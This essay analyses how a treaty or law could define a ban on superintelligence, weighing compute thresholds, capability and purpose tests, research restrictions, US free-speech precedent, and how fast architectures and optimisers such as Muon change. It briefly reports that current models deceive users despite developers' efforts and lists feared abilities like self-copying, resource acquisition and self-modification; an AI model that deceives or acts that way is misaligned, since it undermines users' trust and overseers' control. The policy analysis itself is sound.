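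The reply works for a filter, but a treaty ceiling is a different instrument. Koessler and two other colleagues had written shortly before, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions, and a worldwide ban on larger runs would be an extremely high-stakes one. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ceiling would stop the model from being built. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since a model below the ceiling might get no scrutiny at all. Specialised biology models are a plausible example. Heim and Koessler note that these models need roughly a hundredth of the computing power of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more.

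Supporters of a ceiling can answer that the better measures come too late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but notes that people often discover them only after training a system or even releasing it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot find failures nobody has thought to look for. If the aim is to prevent a model from being built, a crude measure available before training may be more useful than a precise one that comes later.

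Computing power is a crude measure of risk, so the EU AI Act lets a developer show that a model above its compute threshold does not pose a systemic risk. A treaty could offer the same exemption, but its inspectors would then have to judge what a proposed model would be able to do, which counting FLOP was meant to make unnecessary.

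## The case for defining a ban by what the AI can do or is for

Some campaigners and legislators would base the whole law on what a model can do, regardless of how it was built, much as laws against murder apply whatever the weapon. If a treaty banned any AI with certain dangerous abilities, a developer could not escape the ban by inventing a new optimiser, abandoning machine learning or finding a method that uses fewer FLOP. Related proposals would define the ban by what developers are trying to build, or by how many different uses their system could have.

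### Definitions of superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. An introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as something that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the statement doesn't mention any method, threshold or test.

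Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) records the argument that followed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that any workable version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign, and said he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to implement. He has a point, because those rules came to depend on a minimum age, which an employer can check, whereas nobody can check a model's abilities before it exists.

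The MIRI draft treaties go further towards a legal definition. They define superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Unlike the Future of Life Institute's description, this would cover a system that was brilliant at strategy and biology but worse than people at many other tasks. Article I of the report draft forbids anyone from developing superintelligence "by any means", so the central prohibition does not depend on the definition of methods.

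US legislators have combined the two approaches. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and direct the United States to seek international agreements against it. The ban would cover AI that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also cover a system that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance. That would include a model that needed only a small adjustment to do so, whether further training or a better scaffold.

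Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a much lower bar than outperforming everyone at nearly everything. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released its model Astra. Whether Astra is already a superintelligence under the bill depends on which people and which tasks a court uses for the comparison, and the sponsors' summary specifies neither. A court may not have to decide soon, since *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

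### A rule that applies too late

A corporate lawyer criticized this kind of definition in a September 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at a human level across all mental work. The lawyer noted that campaigners often define the AGI they want to ban as whatever could lead to human extinction. If extinction is the only thing that identifies a banned system, nobody can apply the rule until everyone who could enforce it is dead.

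MIRI's definition partly avoids this objection because it refers to what an AI *could* do, so a court could in principle apply it to a system that had harmed no one. But proving conclusively that an AI can destroy humanity would require an experiment that nobody should run, so the court would have to rely on expert witnesses who disagreed. A researcher deciding whether to start a project would have even less evidence.

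One answer is that courts routinely deal with vague terms. TsviBT, a pseudonymous writer on AI risk, pointed out in the essay *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) that a murder verdict can depend on what the killer intended and believed. The lawyer replied that society can survive mistaken verdicts in murder trials, and that the threat of prison discourages people from acts that might count as murder. An AGI ban would probably resemble the EU AI Act, which relies on fines. Companies would treat it as multinationals treat tax law, complying with the wording while avoiding perhaps 80% of what legislators wanted. The penalties Sanders and Casar propose would partly address this concern, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

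A lawyer in Tokyo offered a counterexample in the comments. Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its rules vague and decides when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It publishes answers to companies' questions but does not let them exploit loopholes in those answers. As a result, companies avoid borderline practices. MIRI's Research Controls division, which would also answer questions about a vague rule, could work similarly. But Japanese companies face one authority with a reputation for professionalism, whereas the division would answer to two rival governments, each of which might suspect the other of using the vague rule against its companies.

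The lawyer argued for banning the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, with thresholds as definite as the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors treat as significant. The essay's examples, which were not formal proposals, include an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale and deceive systematically. The Sanders-Casar bill attempts something similar. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include an AI's capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions.

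These abilities are easier to test for than the power to destroy humanity, but they have no standard unit of measurement. Scher and colleagues observe that current models lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A ban on any capacity to deceive would therefore cover ordinary chatbots, and a narrower ban would need a measure of how often a model deceives people, how well, or about what.

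Someone commenting on the essay suggested a measure of general ability devised by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007. They imagined testing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, and defined its intelligence as

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where V is the agent's expected reward in one environment, K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, and the sum runs over all of them. Simple environments have a small K and so count for more. The formula takes no account of how anyone built the agent, so better training methods would not make a legal limit on Υ obsolete. Unfortunately, no procedure can calculate K in general. Inspectors would have to approximate Υ with a selection of tests, and even the commenter doubted that anyone could work out where to put the line.

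### The presumption that links ability to computing power

Scher and colleagues write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". They chose FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do. They think testing the finished model would be too late, because once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

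Their report draft does use evidence of what a model can do where that evidence might come early enough to act on. During an approved training run, the technical body may ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and order a pause if they show worrying capabilities. This only works for runs that inspectors know about.

For other runs, both MIRI drafts use a legal presumption. Article II says that AI development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if the technical body has not authorised it and it violates the limits in Article IV, which contains the FLOP thresholds. Suppose inspectors discover a secret training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company says it was building a model to review contracts. Under the presumption, the inspectors only need to show that the run was too large and unauthorised, instead of having to show what the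 model could have become or what its builders intended.

The presumption could be harsh on careless developers. If the "limits" in Article IV include the duty to get approval above 10^22 FLOP, a hospital that trained a large tumour detector without applying would count as trying to build superintelligence. The text does not say whether the hospital could rebut the presumption. The report draft would let the technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities it considers safe, which would protect hospitals that checked first.

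A more serious limitation is that the presumption depends on thresholds that better methods would undermine. If someone found a way to build a dangerous AI with 10^21 FLOP, the training run would violate no limit in Article IV, and inspectors would still have to prove its purpose or its likely abilities. The presumption also does not apply to Article VIII, so it could not help them decide whether the person who discovered the method had done restricted research. Drafters can rely on it to avoid defining methods only while dangerous AI still takes a lot of computing power to build.

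A US Senate bill, S. 2938, also uses both training compute and abilities in its definitions. According to a summary by the bill tracker Congress Docket, it defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" by the use of more than 10^26 operations in training, and superintelligence by abilities such as operating autonomously over long periods. It also allows the Secretary of Energy to propose another definition of an advanced system, which would need Congress's approval.

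### Tests of purpose and generality

A ban could instead depend on what developers are trying to do, as chemical weapons law does by forbidding toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes. TsviBT suggested making it illegal to conspire to write an AGI, or to pay someone whose job description mentions making one. Such a law would be easy to evade, but TsviBT thought it would still slow the work, since most researchers want to publish their ideas and do something their society approves of. In their notes on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues likewise expect most researchers to prefer a lawful career.

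Purpose would be easy to prove today because several leading companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. They would presumably stop saying so once trying to build it became a crime. A company could then continue the same research and call it office software, and its employees might sincerely believe that was what they were making. A purpose test would also fail to cover a company that built superintelligence by accident. MIRI's researchers worry about such accidents because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

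TsviBT returned to the problem in November 2025, when MIRI's researchers announced their report on LessWrong. TsviBT summarised the research restrictions as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research, and asked whether anyone could find a category that was politically acceptable and still captured most of it. TsviBT then listed some possible tests, describing them as bad ideas meant to prompt better ones:

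- Researchers must declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact. A task as broad as predicting text would not qualify.
- Researchers must show, by removing parts of the system, that it depends on knowledge of its own field.
- A system is banned if other researchers can copy it into another field and it works well there.
- A system is banned if testers can get it to do certain forbidden things.
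- Researchers must explain why their work is promising, and the reasons must be specific to their field.

Aaron Scher, one of the report's lead authors, replied that they "don't have good answers" about the details of Article VIII. Scher thought the problem was reasonably likely to be the next big project, taking a couple of months, and called TsviBT's list a reasonable first pass. The most detailed treaty text available therefore contains a research ban whose scope its drafters considered unfinished.

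### Two tests applied to the transformer and to AlphaFold

These tests can be tried on the transformer, a method whose importance is now known. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced it as a better way to translate English into German and French. The leading translation models of the time mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which makes better use of chips that perform many calculations in parallel. The larger of the paper's two main models took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, less than a four-hundredth of MIRI's lower threshold, so only a restriction on research could have stopped the work.

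AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind described in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. Most people would want a treaty to permit this kind of scientific tool.

If researchers had only needed to declare a specific task, both projects would have passed. This is the right result for AlphaFold 2 but a bad one for the transformer, given how much computing power it later saved. In 2017, translation looked like a well-defined application with obvious benefits, much like those the report draft exempts, though a strict official might have objected that it is a form of predicting text.

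The copying test, by contrast, would have caught the transformer, but only if it applied to the design and not to the trained model. A trained English-to-German translator can do little besides translate, and a trained copy of AlphaFold 2 can do little besides predict protein structures. But the transformer's design works very well when other researchers train it afresh on different data. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, showed this by retraining it to analyse the grammar of English sentences, and a year later OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model.

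It would probably have spared AlphaFold 2, whose design relies heavily on facts about proteins. The system compares its target with related proteins, and DeepMind found that accuracy dropped substantially when it had fewer than about 30 of them. But one of AlphaFold 2's main components is adapted from the transformer, so officials would have to decide whether a design counts as copyable when only part of it is. ESMFold, a protein-structure model that Meta's researchers released in 2022, would be more likely to be banned. Much of its skill comes from a transformer that learned to fill in missing amino acids, as earlier models had learned to fill in missing words.

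The copying test also covers far too much. Standard optimisers work in almost every field that uses machine learning, and so do many ordinary statistical methods. Someone has to try a design in a second field before the result is known. In 2017 that would have needed little compute, since the smaller transformer took 12 hours to train on eight chips. But officials would have learned from its success at grammar only that the design was versatile, not that scaling it up would lead to ChatGPT.

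The MIRI book draft would have restricted the transformer without requiring any foresight, because the transformer was a more efficient architecture and the draft's list of methods includes architectures. Under the report draft, by contrast, officials would have had to decide whether a translation project advanced "general cognitive capabilities" towards superintelligence. TsviBT warned that a committee under pressure to allow more research could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary. In 2017 Google could have shown such a committee better translations, while anyone who wanted to restrict the transformer could have offered only a guess about the future.

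## The case against restricting AI research at all

Opponents of research restrictions argue that no committee should have the power to stop work like the transformer, because a committee in 2017 could only have guessed where it would lead. Some doubt that advanced AI is very dangerous, while others accept the danger but expect a ban to make it worse. Many of their arguments come from a 2023 debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can. The debate was about pauses in general, but the arguments apply especially to the MIRI drafts, which would ban teaching and publishing prohibited research as well as doing it.

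### Harmless research and safety research

Suppose a doctoral student wants to study why some optimisers waste computing power. Under the report draft, the project is lawful unless it would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, which the student can't know before doing it. The student could ask the technical body, but it has no deadline for answering, and the student could always choose a safer topic instead of waiting. American lawyers call this a chilling effect. It most strongly deters cautious people who want to obey the law, who aren't the people the drafters have most reason to fear.

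In a podcast debate, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Dean Ball argued that any statute would have to define superintelligence, and that "you actually end up banning many things that we would want". Ball's example was a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences and reasoned better than any lawyer. Ball expected such a system by about 2030, without the dangers Tegmark feared.

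Tegmark replied that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence, because it could instead require companies to show independent experts that a product's harms are acceptably small, as drug companies must. Ball doubted that anyone could show this for such a general technology, and expected threatened industries to use the regulator to block change. Even if Tegmark is right about products, his answer doesn't help much with research, because a researcher asking for permission may have only an idea and nothing yet to test.

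A ban could also hold back the work meant to make AI safe. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that "alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. One of Belrose's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic used it to turn language models into helpful assistants, which made the models both safer and more useful. Belrose predicted that officials would start vetting safety projects for side effects on capability, and would slow them as the US Food and Drug Administration slows medical research.

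The report draft is open to this objection. Article VIII exempts research on specific applications but has no exemption for safety research. Research on a training method that makes general-purpose models more honest could therefore be restricted if the method also makes them significantly more capable.

Another part of Belrose's case has weakened. Belrose feared that a pause would leave safety researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test their ideas on, and recalled that before 2020, when they had no general-purpose model to study, they produced mostly theory that turned out to be wrong. The MIRI agreement would let people keep running existing models, which are now far more capable than GPT-4. Ball's version of the worry still applies, because finding out whether a much stronger system is safe may require building large parts of it. Ball said that if only an officially approved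 group could do that, the result would be a monopoly or a government cartel.

### Policing ideas

Enforcing a ban on AI research means keeping track of people, because a method, unlike a chip, may exist only in somebody's head. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees, and that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments might manage by watching a few thousand specialists as long as dangerous training requires a large data centre, but they would have a reason to watch millions of people if it ever required only a home computer.

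Belrose expected a pause to become harder to enforce every year as hardware got cheaper and smaller, and argued that a world government strong enough to enforce one would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe". Belrose referred readers to Matthew Barnett, who warned about indefinite pauses in the same debate, for the fuller argument.

MIRI's researchers agree that cheaper training would require more intrusive controls, and give this as a reason to restrict research now. In *Why a research ban?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, controls "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly". Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think trying would be morally undesirable.

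The disagreement is therefore about whether a research ban would keep dangerous training expensive for long. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. They expect a ban on publishing to deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Their figure is a guess, and how reassuring it is depends on how many people could make progress. One in a thousand of the 70,000 conference-goers is 70 people, whom agencies could plausibly follow, but if ten million people could make progress, agencies would have to follow 10,000. Their reply is much stronger at the start of a halt than after methods have improved despite the ban.

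Belrose also objects that proposals for a pause usually ignore hardware. If the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would grow sixteenfold in a decade, and lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in capability. The report draft does address this objection, because Article VIII also restricts research into better chips. The drawback is that the ban then covers a second industry, whose relevant companies employ around a million people by Scher and colleagues' estimate.

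Scher and colleagues respond to the general fear of authoritarian government by arguing that the present AI race is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. To limit abuse of the treaty's own powers, Scher and colleagues propose multilateral control, transparency and narrowly drawn authority. A vague category of restricted research would undermine the effort to keep that authority narrow.

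### Delay, and research outside the ban

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to publicise the dangers of advanced AI, has since argued that waiting is dangerous too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ordinary ageing and disease. He considers only the interests of people now alive, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

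A rough calculation, much simpler than Bostrom's models, shows why. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would save more living people than it lost only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to cut the risk by more than 15 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could not justify such a halt by this calculation, while Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, easily could. The answer also changes for anyone who counts future generations, because extinction would prevent them from ever living.

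In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he turns 65. The living people who would benefit from faster AI development would also be taking the risk.

Bostrom does not oppose every restriction. He argues that, under many assumptions, the best course is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He describes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduces. A ban on research would slow the first stage, which he wants to speed up.

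The benefits of delay also depend on how many countries join. Belrose thought a worldwide pause very unlikely. If only some Western governments imposed one, Belrose expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and other governments to invest heavily to get ahead. Scher and colleagues largely agree about partial bans. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

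The proposed solution is a near-universal coalition that denies chips to countries outside it. This would stop outsiders from training large models, but they could still develop algorithms and test them in small experiments. Anyone could then email the results to people in the coalition. A research ban is therefore easier to get around than a limit on chips, although it could still slow progress if it applied to most of the best researchers.

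### Free speech and algorithms in the United States

American courts could strike down part of the ban even if the Senate ratified the treaty, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, courts presume that a prior restraint (a government order that forbids people to publish something) is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect a scheme for keeping AI research secret to count as a classic prior restraint. Their assessment is more credible because Aaron Scher supports restrictions and is also a lead author of MIRI's report.

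Much of the relevant law grew out of disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had devised, called Snuffle, with a paper explaining it. Federal rules required a licence, and Bernstein complained that they stopped him from teaching the algorithm or presenting it at conferences. A district court in 1996 and an appeals court in 1999 sided with him because cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no higher court decided the matter. A new optimiser published as a paper with a few lines of code closely resembles Snuffle. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not a model's parameters, which nobody can read as an expression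 of ideas.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said judges should also consider what the code can do. The plaintiff, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on a website. Officials had allowed him to export a printed book chapter containing such code, but not the electronic version. That distinction would be useless for a training algorithm, since any competent programmer can turn a printed page of algebra into working code.

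*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more helpful to a government. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it. By the same reasoning, a government might be able to ban ready-to-run training software. It would have more trouble banning a paper that explained the algorithm, because the purpose of that ban would be to stop readers from learning the idea.

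A case about guns may soon change these rules. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents computer files for 3D-printing firearms. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous appeals court that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". According to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, the court set out a five-factor test for distinguishing the two and ruled against the files' publisher because it had not provided enough facts about them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of claiming protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code. The publisher has appealed to the Supreme Court, which told New Jersey in September to respond, as Edwards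 (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*.

The lower court in the New Jersey case had also rejected a complaint that the law was too vague. It found that an ordinary person could tell which files the law covered and what they must not be able to do. A file either can help a printer make a gun or it can't, but no comparable test shows whether a paper on optimisers would be a material advance towards superintelligence.

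### Nuclear secrets, munitions and patents

The closest precedent for a ban on ideas is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Scher and colleagues cite. It restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" unless officials decided that publication was safe. Such information is "born secret," meaning that the restriction applies as soon as someone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Congress could write a similar rule for training algorithms, which would make it illegal for researchers to publish them without clearance.

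It is unclear whether the nuclear rule is itself constitutional. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A district judge blocked it, reasoning that a nuclear war could end everything, including free speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

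The Progressive case would be a weak precedent for restricting AI research. Judges usually ask whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a test from the 1971 dispute over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. At the time of the Progressive case in 1979, everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher note that there has not yet been a comparable demonstration of AI's dangers, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. A ban on publishing a 30% improvement in an optimiser would be especially hard to justify under this test, because the harm would depend on many later discoveries.

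Encryption controls are a limited precedent for restricting AI research because they governed exports. The United States listed encryption as a munition until 1996, but Americans could lawfully invent, use and sell it at home. A similar rule for training algorithms would restrict giving them to foreigners but would not restrict domestic research. Foreign researchers could still make the same discoveries, as foreign cryptographers did.

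The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 avoids vagueness. When someone applies for a patent on an invention that might endanger national security, the government can order the inventor not to disclose or use it. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of such orders on cryptography. Each order concerns a particular invention, so its recipient knows what is forbidden. A government could treat a training algorithm the same way if its inventor applied for a patent, but the act would not cover an inventor who posted it online instead.

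Under new legislation, an American agency could take most of a year to revise the category of restricted research. A major rule normally needs up to 90 days for White House review, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more for a second review. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive these steps. That would help the rules keep up with new methods, but it would also take away researchers' chance to object that a definition was too broad.

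### Whether a necessary ban can also be narrow

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend restricting AI research as a practical necessity and hope it will do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

It is hard to design a ban on AI research that is both necessary and narrow. Much of the steady progress in methods that worries the ban's supporters comes from people who are not trying to build superintelligence. Banning only research aimed at superintelligence would therefore leave most of that progress untouched, and stopping it would require a ban that covered much of machine learning. If the banned category stays vague, officials will decide case by case what it covers, and researchers will have to guess the outcome.

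A vague ban might still slow AI down, because universities and large companies would avoid any research that might be prohibited. Supporters might welcome that caution as part of the ban's purpose. Vagueness therefore leaves the MIRI researchers' argument from necessity mostly intact, but it defeats their claim that the ban would be narrow. It also defeats much of their answer on surveillance, because agencies enforcing an unclear rule would have grounds to investigate almost anyone in the field.

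Drafters could reduce the problem by regulating what people do with large computers and leaving publication alone. The approved-techniques list already works this way, since it applies only to larger training runs and does not forbid anyone to describe an unlisted method. For discoveries made in smaller experiments, a government could borrow from the patent system and issue an order that names the discovery and can be appealed in court. Researchers would then know which discoveries were restricted. But officials could issue the order only after they heard about the discovery, and by then the paper might already be online.

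## How quickly architectures, optimisers, data methods and reinforcement learning change

If a law names particular methods, researchers know exactly what it covers, but it only works while developers keep using those methods. How long it would work depends on how fast developers replace their architectures, optimisers, data methods and reinforcement learning algorithms. The best evidence comes from companies that publish their models' parameters together with a technical report on how they built them. In 2026 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), published especially detailed reports.

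### Architectures

Before 2017 a strong language model was usually an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries a running summary forward as it reads. The transformer replaced the summary with a calculation called attention. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query *q* with each earlier key *k*, and takes a weighted average of the values *v*:

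output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ)

The better a key matches the query, the more its value counts. But the millionth token in a document needs a million comparisons, and the model has to keep a million keys and values in memory.

Developers soon began replacing the transformer's parts without changing its name. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) had to restore older versions of four components, including the method for tracking word order, to compare a modern transformer with an early one.

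A bigger change was the mixture-of-experts layer, which lets DeepSeek-R1 use only a small share of its parameters on each token. In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same block of calculations after attention. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Google's GShard had more than 600 billion parameters in 2020 and used two experts per token, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). DeepSeek published a version with many smaller experts in January 2024 and used it in DeepSeek-V2 that May. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used 8 of its 384 experts per token in July 2025, and Kimi K3 used 16 of 896 a year later.

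Attention has changed most since 2025, because companies want models that can work through very long documents and tasks. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model, previewed in April 2026, whose layers alternate between two shortcuts. The first merges the keys and values of every four tokens into a single entry, then reads only the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in the larger V4 model. The second merges every 128 tokens and reads all the resulting entries, about 7,800 for a million-token document. By September DeepSeek had dropped the second shortcut. Its next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses only a revised form of the first, in which many layers reuse an earlier layer's selection.

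Moonshot took a different route with linear attention. The newsletter codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, gives the algebra. If the weight is simply q · kᵢ, without the exponential, the sum can be rearranged:

Σ (q · kᵢ)vᵢ = qᵀS, where S = Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ

Because the query is now outside the sum, the model can add each token to the running matrix S and then discard its key and value. In K3, S is 128 by 128 however long the document is, so it can't hold a million tokens without mixing them together. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, therefore lets each row fade at its own rate and erases an old entry before writing a similar one. K3 also keeps a compressed form of ordinary attention in 24 of its 93 layers, so it can still look up an exact word from much earlier in the document.

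Moonshot tested Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, in a smaller model in October 2025 and used it in K3 nine months later. Researchers had published the basic idea of linear attention in 2020, so a treaty that named "linear attention" that year would have covered K3 six years in advance. If the treaty had named "the transformer" instead, K3's status would have been open to dispute, because 69 of its layers don't use the transformer's original form of attention.

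Some changes are so small that it is hard to say whether the method has changed. Between the test model and K3, Moonshot limited how fast a row of S can fade, which let more of the calculation run on a chip's fastest circuits. Diogenes and Oratis comment in their study notes *Kimi K3* that the algorithm did not change, "only the range of one quantity did". Under MIRI's book draft, the change would still be restricted research because it made the model more efficient.

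### Optimisers

For most of the past decade nearly every large language model used Adam, an optimiser published in December 2014, or its close relative AdamW. Adam treats the model as a list of separate parameters. For each one, it keeps a running average of the slope and divides it by the slope's typical size, so that parameters with very different slopes move by similar amounts.

Most parameters actually sit in matrices, and Muon takes advantage of this. Keller Jordan and colleagues developed it in 2024 for public speed contests, in which entrants try to train a small model to a set level of error in the shortest time. They published a description on 8 December that year. Muon starts with momentum, which means it adds the latest slopes to a fading total of earlier ones. It then makes the resulting matrix approximately orthogonal before using it to change the parameters:

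M ← μM + G

O ← orthogonalise(M)

W ← W − ηO

W is a matrix of parameters, G holds their slopes, M is the momentum, μ sets how slowly old slopes fade (0.95 in DeepSeek-V4) and η is the step size.

The middle line distinguishes Muon. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe independent directions and Σ contains the strength of M in each. Usually a few directions dominate, so an ordinary step would mostly repeat the same few changes. Muon sets every strength to one, which leaves UVᵀ, so the weaker directions contribute as much to the step as the dominant ones.

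Working out U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by repeatedly multiplying matrices. DeepSeek does this in ten rounds. In the last two, each strength *s* becomes 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵, so a strength of 0.5 would rise to about 0.83 after the first of these and 0.999 after the second.

Researchers at Moonshot tried Muon on a larger model in February 2025. In July, *Kimi K2* (2025) reported using a modified version to train a model with a trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens. Within seven months of its published description, Muon had gone from training 124-million-parameter models in a hobbyists' contest to training one 8,000 times larger.

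DeepSeek used Muon to train most of V4 but kept AdamW for some parts. *Motif 3* (2026) names Muon as the primary optimiser for another large model. K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were trained with Muon applied separately to each attention head, one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek also used a third optimiser on the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. This optimiser repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of an update.

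Even the names of optimisers would give a treaty drafter trouble. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) cites papers on variants called Monarch–Muon and Muown, and a drafter who wanted to ban Muon would have to specify whether the ban covered them.

Developers can also solve the same problem by changing either the optimiser or the architecture. While training with Muon, Moonshot found that some attention scores grew dangerously large. It changed the optimiser to check the scores after each update and shrink the matrices responsible. DeepSeek instead built a normalising step into the architecture, so it did not need Moonshot's change. A treaty that restricted only optimisers would have left DeepSeek's solution legal. MIRI's definition avoids this gap by covering both optimisers and architectures.

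### Data

OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 in 2019 largely from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. Later developers wrote programs to select the text. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out web pages that software had generated in bulk, because models can deteriorate if they train on too much of such text. For V4.1-Flash, it also removed poor machine translations and the output of weaker models, on the grounds that they mostly repeat what other documents contain.

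Developers now use models to write much of their training data too. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) describes how Moonshot had a model rewrite factual passages a chunk at a time and turn mathematical texts into something like a student's study notes. The aim was to get more use out of good human writing, which is running short. In January 2024, 18 months before Kimi K2, researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University had described rewriting web pages for the same purpose.

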